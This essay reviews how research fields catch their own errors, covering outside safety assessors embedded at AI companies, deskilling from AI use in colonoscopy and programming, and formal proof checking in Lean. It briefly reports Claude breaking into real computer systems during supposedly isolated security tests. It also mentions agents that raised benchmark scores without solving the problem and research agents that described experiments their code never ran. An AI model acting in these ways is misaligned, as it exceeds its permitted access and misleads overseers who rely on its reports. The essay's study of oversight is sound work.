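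With a range that wide, outsiders would want to analyze the data themselves, but they can't. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Unlike the researchers who found the brain-imaging error, readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

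Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, had argued against this kind of arrangement in September. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives three reasons: companies could learn from one another's methods, scientists with different incentives could join in, and readers could judge the evaluators, which they can't do if an evaluator visits a company and reports only a verdict. She accepts that protecting trade secrets makes full openness impossible.

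Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts instead from a company's safety claims. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify these claims one at a time. That would give companies a reason to make claims precise enough to test. But a company might choose claims that are easy to defend, and these might not include the most important assumption.

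### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The main differences between these arrangements and METR's at Anthropic are as follows.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
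|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, including faster AI research | Six staff with employee-like access; no veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
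| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. That right matters because Apollo cannot freely publish what OpenAI's staff tell it. Under a rule quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish something important it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for redactions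 merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining a handful of models, at least one of which is available only inside OpenAI. It can read the models' raw reasoning but can't publish results on the internal model. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It will also give an unredacted copy of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people who don't report to OpenAI's management will see all the findings, though outside scientists won't.

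Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors. But he objects that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which seems fair given its main audience.

### Can a guest be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says he thinks METR can't be one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared his proposed embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only what Anthropic allows it and can take away. He adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses. He argues that an accountant with such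 ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

People also move between AI companies and outside reviewers. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that AI companies are imposing an unprecedented level of risk on society, so he seems unlikely to go easy on his former employer. He also knows how the company works, which an outsider would need months to learn. But someone who learned to think about AI risk at Anthropic may still share its assumptions.

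METR's record so far is evidence that it doesn't simply defer to Anthropic. It takes no payment from Anthropic, although it has used free computing credits. It called the risk report inadequate when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk in all three reviews, in May, October and November. The conclusion may have been right each time, or METR may be reluctant to dispute what Anthropic cares about most. We can't tell which from three cases in which nobody knows the true risk.

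Preparing material for outside review can itself reveal mistakes. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to send to METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a subsequent search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other incidents as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so this result again depends partly on Claude.

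Freedom from pressure is only one kind of independence. An evaluator with legal powers, its own funding and no personal ties to the company could still miss the same errors as the company's researchers if it relied on the same tests and the same theory of how models behave. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its staff have a mistaken idea of what a dangerous model would look like, both companies' assessments could pass its review for the same wrong reason, and the public would see two favorable verdicts.

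## Loss of unaided skill: evidence from colonoscopy and programming

Outside evaluators such as METR can find a flaw in a company's safety case only if their staff can recognize one. The same is true of peer reviewers and anyone who checks a research agent's work. Many of these people now use AI every day and may be getting worse at finding errors without it.

### Lost skill, missing skill and misplaced trust

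People can lose a skill when they stop practicing it. Newcomers who have always had AI may never acquire it. People who still have the skill may accept a machine's wrong answer instead of using their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias.

These problems need different remedies. An expert who is out of practice can probably recover by practicing, and one who trusts AI too much might only need to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. But newcomers who never learned to find errors need teachers who know how, and such teachers may be scarce, as they were in Soviet biology after a generation had trained without genetics.

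The clearest example of skill decay involves accountants and software much older than today's AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Evidence that AI could have a similar effect on experts comes mainly from medicine.

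### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

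The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. That left 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

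These percentages don't measure what share of adenomas the doctors found, because nobody knows how many they missed. They would also fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Those patients were slightly younger, which would lower the percentage, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma.

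Adjusting for the doctors' workload is harder. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centers did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study had no record of how long they spent looking.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects these and other published objections. One is that two related measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weak for the first measure, the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is as large, in relative terms, as the one in the main result. The second measure, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind), did not fall at all, but these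 were so rare that the study could not have ruled out a drop of nearly half.

The fall was also uneven, with the five women among the 19 doctors accounting for about two-thirds of it. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups that start with unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average even when nothing else has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large drops at the centers that started highest.

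### A trial that removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

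| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group became significantly worse after losing it, but a modest loss could have gone undetected. The results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and a few of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

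The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors could still recognize an adenoma but may have been looking less carefully because they were used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

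A temporary lapse in attention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but it would do as much harm while it lasted. Few researchers are likely to give up AI, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Lenharo that more research was needed to confirm the effect. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a third study, calls that study's results reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors in the study kept up their unaided detection over three years of AI use, although they may also have improved with experience.

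### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write correct code for both programs. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

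The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. Using AI saved only about two minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own.

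More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So established researchers who move into a new area with AI's help may also fail to learn how to find mistakes in it.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups:

| Use of AI | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
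|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a few questions, then let AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had AI find faults or confirm that code worked | 4 | 24% | 31 |

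The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, slightly better than the programmers who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The people who relied on AI to check their code did worst and took the longest.

People chose how to use the assistant, though, and the groups are very small. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, and would have done well anyway. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary that the study doesn't show these habits caused the differences. The programmers also took the quiz right after the task, so the study doesn't show whether those without AI would still have been ahead a month later.

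*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI for help did worse once it was no longer available, and they asked more often when asking was easy. Weaker solvers may have asked for more help, which would explain part of the result.

### Researchers looking for errors

The most direct evidence about researchers comes from *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). In 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce the main results, look for coding errors and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper or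 the code themselves.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Free to use ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams that could use ChatGPT as they liked found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the paper's claims) as teams with no AI. Lost or missing skill can't explain this, because teams were assigned at random and the exercise took one day. Automation bias might explain it, if people stopped looking when ChatGPT reported no errors. But among teams allowed to use ChatGPT freely, those that used it more tended to find more errors, although that difference could be due to chance. Writing prompts and reading answers may instead have used up time that the other teams spent on the code.

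ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o at the time. Current models are much better at finding coding errors, so a team using one might well beat a team without AI. The experiment is still a warning that giving capable people an AI tool can make them worse at an important part of the job while their other results look normal. A journal that tracked only whether teams could reproduce a paper's results would have seen almost no difference (94% versus 91%).

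There is even less evidence for peer reviewers. The ICML experiment by Kim and colleagues compared reviews written under different AI rules, but did not test whether using AI made reviewers worse at reviewing without it afterwards. The NeurIPS experiment wasn't designed to test this either. To test it, someone would have to give reviewers papers with planted errors before and after months of AI use, with no AI allowed either time. Nobody appears to have done this.

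### Does unaided skill still matter?

Perhaps it doesn't matter if people lose a skill that machines have made unnecessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology has improved enough for them to handle many of those complications without opening it.

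AI reviewers may be making similar progress. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while two editors at a cardiology journal mostly preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts.

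An invented example shows when Chehade's argument holds. Suppose a set of papers contains 100 errors, 20 of which are in the AI's blind spot. The AI catches 80% of the other 80 errors. A skilled person catches half of all errors, including half of those in the blind spot, and a person who has lost skill catches a quarter.

| Who checks | Caught among the 80 errors AI can see | Caught among the 20 it can't | Total |
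|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person alone | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| AI and skilled person | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| AI and less skilled person | 68 | 5 | 73 |
| AI alone | 64 | 0 | 64 |

Chehade's argument holds for the total number of errors caught, since even the AI working alone catches more than the skilled person working alone. But the loss of skill halves the number caught in the AI's blind spot, and a better AI would not make up for this unless it could detect those errors. If it caught all 80 errors outside its blind spot, the number that survived would depend entirely on how many of the others the person caught.

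Surgeons also find out quickly when they can't handle a complication, because the patient gets worse. But an error in a paper that AI can't detect may go unnoticed, especially if the person checking the paper looks only at what the AI has flagged.

The evidence suggests that AI reviewers have large blind spots. In Litvak's test, the planted errors that every AI system missed were all omissions. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models on 1,404 conference submissions. Even together, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Some of those weaknesses were probably minor or mistaken, but it's unlikely that all were. Mueller tried six remedies, including a wider variety of models, and none made the models' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores.

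Mueller could measure what the models missed only because people had noticed it. If human reviewers lose skill, they will raise fewer of the points that AI misses, and the same measurement will make AI look better even if it hasn't improved. This is one reason for people to keep doing some of the checking without AI.

Doctors in Poland may have become worse at unaided colonoscopy after they started using AI. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later rates makes AI appear to help, although both were lower than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomized trials have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already come to rely on it.

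## Mathematics: a field where AI has improved error detection

Mathematicians can now check many proofs by writing formal versions and having a computer program verify them. This check doesn't rely on their own skill or on an AI model's judgment. Writing a formal version used to take people years. In 2026, AI systems wrote formal versions of two of the best-known proofs in mathematics within weeks, and one of these projects exposed a serious flaw in an argument from 1986.

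### How a proof checker works

AI systems most often use a language called Lean for this work. Users type in definitions, a statement and a proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) that Lean translates all this "right down to the bare-bones axioms of mathematics" and checks that the proof is valid.

Take the claim that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. Lean builds the natural numbers by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding one, and it defines addition by two rules:

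- *a* + 0 = *a*
- *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1

The claim looks like the first rule, but the zero is on the other side, and nobody has yet proved that the order doesn't matter. Many human readers would accept a proof that simply cited the first rule. Lean would reject it. A proof that Lean accepts has to go through these steps:

1. When *n* is 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0.
2. Suppose the claim is true for some number *k*, so 0 + *k* = *k*. The second rule gives 0 + (*k* + 1) = (0 + *k*) + 1, which is then *k* + 1. So the claim is also true for the next number.
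3. Since the claim is true for 0, and for the next number whenever it is true for one, it is true for all of them.

A small program called the kernel checks proofs in Lean. The rest of Lean, and any AI model a mathematician uses, can only propose steps. Bluffs and persuasive mistakes from an AI model don't influence the check, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. For the same reason, collaborators don't have to trust one another. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, thinks mathematicians most love being able to work with people they have never met.

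However, the kernel is a shared tool, like the brain-imaging packages, so a mistake in it could affect every proof. Lean has had one soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false proof. But the kernel is much smaller than the proofs it checks, so people can examine it closely. They can also recheck old proofs after fixing the kernel, or write a second kernel and compare the results.

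### The enormous theorem

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists all of them, as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages, though Scientific American notes that some people put the page count closer to 10,000.

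The proof was so long that mathematicians had to rely partly on one another's word. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker count trust and consensus among the themes of the proof's history. In a 2024 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a participant thought it would be hopeless for people to formalize the proof and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

The AI company Axiom Math announced a complete Lean version on October 26, 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days, or nearly 2,900 lines for every page of the original.

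The work exposed many problems in the published articles, most of them minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. Agents could not skip a doubtful step, as a tired reader might, because the kernel would reject anything that depended on it.

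The largest problem involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the 1986 proof depended. The theorem itself is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

The theorem was true, so mathematicians could use it for 40 years without any sign of trouble. They could have found the flaw only by checking the proof itself, whereas a false theorem might eventually have led somebody to a contradiction.

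### Fermat's Last Theorem

A month and a half earlier, Anthropic had released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalize a proof since 2024. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he notes that Claude followed a 1995 account of the original proof rather than the modern one he was formalizing.

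Human checking had already worked well for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's first version, from 1993, contained an error, which he repaired with his former student Richard Taylor (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). But few proofs attract as much attention.

A formal proof of a theorem doesn't necessarily confirm the papers behind it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's code with the literature. The code proves the right final statement, but some of its intermediate results cover only the special curves that the proof needs, while the corresponding results in the papers are more general. A paper's more general result could therefore contain an error that the project did not check for. The comparison did not establish any mathematical error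 in the papers or the code.

### What the kernel can't check

The kernel verifies that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, published on Xena (2026), Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

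That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so no counterexample could exist. Lean would then accept a very short proof that had no bearing on Fermat's problem.

Readers may also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code. About 290 of the results did, but Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that in about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture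 open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

OpenAI had not said otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining results will fail. But people had not yet done all the necessary checks. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

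Making that comparison can take a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification theorem uses about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups. These definitions come from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic group definitions.

He considers Axiom's proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If the agents had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and they could not have proved the list complete. The proof is much weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, since a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete. Mathematicians could look for such mistakes by comparing the definitions with ones that other people wrote. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in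 Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves how many elements each one has.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

In an earlier project, a team led by Johan Commelin verified a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist who had "some small lingering doubts" about it. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and needed to make only minor corrections. Scholze called Lean an assistant for finding a way through a "thick jungle".

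His doubts were settled, but mathematicians also read proofs to learn why something is true and what else might be true. People who don't understand a theorem are less likely to notice that a definition is slightly wrong, or that someone has applied the theorem where it doesn't hold. Nobody will read 43.1 million lines of code for insight. Tau Ceti's developers say they don't aim to digest mathematical knowledge the way a library written by people can.

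A proof checker also cannot determine whether a theorem matters. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to "formalize everything as quickly as possible". They think a badly run effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. Speed is no longer the obstacle. Nine days after the classification, Axiom released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, which it describes in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

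### AI audits of ordinary papers

Most mathematics papers still have no formal proof, but AI models can look for mistakes in them directly. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, summarizes one such audit in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv and search for counterexamples, meaning specific cases where a theorem fails. The audit included verifying each counterexample and classifying the error's severity.

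| Most serious problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| A literal gap, but the meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| A minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| A major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last row amounts to 39 papers in the earlier group and two in the later one. Even with a count as small as two, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since minor errors also fell by nearly half.

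Gehrunger thinks some authors probably ran an AI check before posting and fixed the errors it found. Many colleagues have told him that they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. His other, less comfortable explanation is that a model may be worse at finding errors in an argument that AI helped to write. By then, more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI.

The fall is hard to interpret even if the first explanation is correct. Nobody knows the auditor's catch rate, but suppose it originally found 60% of major errors. Then about 9.9% of the earlier papers had a major error, including 4.0% with errors the auditor could not detect. If authors checked their drafts with a similar model, they would have removed only errors that the auditor could detect. The true error rate in the later papers would then be 1.46% + 4.0%, or about 5.4%. Major errors would have fallen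 by 45%, while the rate measured by the audit fell by 75%. The auditor would now be catching only 27% of the remaining errors.

Under these assumptions, the papers improved, but by less than the audit suggests. If AI-written arguments also introduced new errors that the model can't detect, the total number of errors might not have fallen. To find out, somebody would have to check the later papers with a method their authors had not already used.

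The audit also could not catch a bad proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample to the theorem exists. If the model had searched for counterexamples to the Unbalanced Group Theorem, it would have found none.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked for a wider range of mistakes in 2,500 machine-learning papers that had passed peer review. One run of GPT-5 searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second run removed false alarms. In one paper, this AI Checker found a dataset described as 100 times larger than it was.

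The researchers reviewed 316 mistakes that the AI Checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially substantive, but they had chosen papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake. When they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, the checker caught 60%.

Across all 2,500 papers, the AI Checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. After allowing for false alarms and misses, this suggests about 6.5 real mistakes per paper, if planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones. Most would not change a paper's conclusions, but human reviewers had let them through, and the AI Checker found hundreds of real mistakes that people could confirm. At the NeurIPS conference, the number flagged per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices may explain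 part of this increase, but the number also rose in the first ten pages.

### A mistake that economists missed for 40 years

Finding a deep error in an argument is harder than finding a wrong number. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested AI models on four published papers whose flaws he had helped identify or correct. One was Nobel laureate Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has been cited more than 2,000 times. It contains a false proposition that was not corrected in print until May 2026.

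Toda checked the proposition with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Refine, a commercial tool for checking papers. None of them found the real error unaided. ChatGPT Pro described the proof as not fully rigorous but still called the result correct. When Toda asked about one step, it answered that the step did not follow, and it later constructed a counterexample different from the published one. Gemini acknowledged its mistake only after he uploaded the paper that refuted Tirole. An economist who had only asked several models for a verdict would have found that they agreed with one another and with readers over the previous 40 years.

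The models did better on a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. Its proof made the tempting but false assumption that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep making sizable jumps. The sequence sin(√*t*) is a counterexample, because it swings between −1 and 1 forever in smaller and smaller steps. ChatGPT Pro found the flaw after a single request to check the proof, then proved the original result more elegantly than the published correction had. That correction dated from 2023, so the model may have seen it in training.

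From tests he ran in the spring of 2026, Toda concluded that a competent economist with a leading model could already outperform ordinary peer review, but that AI could not yet refute economic theory on its own. By October, GPT-6.1 Sol was finding counterexamples to published theorems without anyone telling it where to look, so his second conclusion may already be out of date.

### Which other fields are like this

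Mathematicians make exact claims and agree on what would show that a claim is wrong. A critic with a valid counterexample doesn't need a reputation or an ally on the editorial board, so correction can follow quickly. OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts in a day, whereas Liebig defended his meat extract for decades. When there is a formal proof, mathematicians can also check the reasoning without relying on the AI model that produced it or a similar one.

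Programmers can get much of the same benefit by writing down what a program is supposed to do and proving that it does it. But they can leave something out of the description. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, but forgets to require that the list contain the same items it was given. A program that always returned an empty list would pass. Theoretical computer science and parts of cryptography are also well suited to formal proof, because many of their claims are theorems.

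Lean can catch only some of the errors in economic theory. Another of Toda's four papers, by Jianjun Miao and Pengfei Wang, used the word "bubble" inconsistently, and under the standard definition their model has no bubbles. Lean could have confirmed their algebra without revealing this, because it would have accepted whatever definition they gave it. Economists also have to decide whether real investors behave like the ones in a model, which they can't establish by proof.

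In experimental science, an AI auditor can recalculate a table and Lean can verify a statistical formula, but neither can show that the researchers collected the data as they described or reported every group they tested. Alignment researchers can use formal proofs for some of their work, but many of their most important questions have no clear test of success. Even if they proved that a simplified model of an AI system never deceives its users, someone would still have to judge whether the real system is enough like the model.

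## What the cases share, how a field can tip, and the warning signs

| Case | Pressure | Check that failed or held | First visible sign | What restored detection, or could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Demand for quick harvests, then terror | Open criticism failed | Farms had to use vernalization before anyone had tested it properly | Stalin's death, the physicists' support, and the return of genetics teaching |
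| Experimental psychology | Journals wanted positive results | Peer review failed; replication with new data held | Almost every published study had worked | Large replication projects and Registered Reports |
| Brain-imaging software | Convenient shared tools and default settings | Comparing packages failed; testing them on resting scans held | Many papers skipped a standard correction | Open code and shared scans |
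| AI reviewers at conferences | More papers than people can read | AI reviewers catch many errors but miss some of the same ones | Reviews of the same paper repeat one another | Human reviewers and tests with planted errors |
| Autonomous research systems | Agents have to deliver a finished paper | Reading the manuscript failed; reading the logs and code worked better | Papers describe experiments that the code never ran | Full records of each project |
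| Automated alignment researchers | Speed, and training on human approval | Hidden benchmarks mostly held for known faults | Agents raised a score without solving the problem | Practice tasks with known answers |
| Safety assessments | Release schedules and shared assumptions | Outside review partly held | METR accepted a conclusion but not much of the case for it | More access, and tests of the shared assumptions |
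| Unaided skill | Daily reliance on AI | Doctors' unaided checking may have weakened | Polish doctors found adenomas less often without AI | Regular work without AI |
| Mathematics | Proofs too long for people to check fully | Formal proof held | A computer-checked version exposed a flaw from 1986 | Formal proof, with people checking the definitions |

When fields failed to detect their mistakes, people usually kept checking, and the checks passed. Forty-eight speakers supported Lysenko or complained about geneticists in 1948, and an imaging laboratory that switched software packages could have found the same false cluster again. The amount of checking in a field is therefore poor evidence that the checking works. Fields began to detect their mistakes again when somebody used information that the usual checkers had not used, such as data from new volunteers or scans of people at rest.

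The first visible sign may also point to the wrong fault. A survey cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 41% of 241 brain-imaging studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction for multiple tests. The hidden fault was in the corrections themselves, but a reader could have concluded from this finding that the field was careless with statistics.

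### Punishment, rewards and feedback from practice

Soviet genetics is the only case in which a state punished critics. *Anti-science kills* reports that the terror also reached other sciences, including astrophysics. The terror also deprived the country of good ideas. Alexander Serebrovsky proposed using rearranged chromosomes to control insect pests through their own breeding, decades before others developed the approach, but *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* describes how his proposal made no progress in the turmoil of the 1930s.

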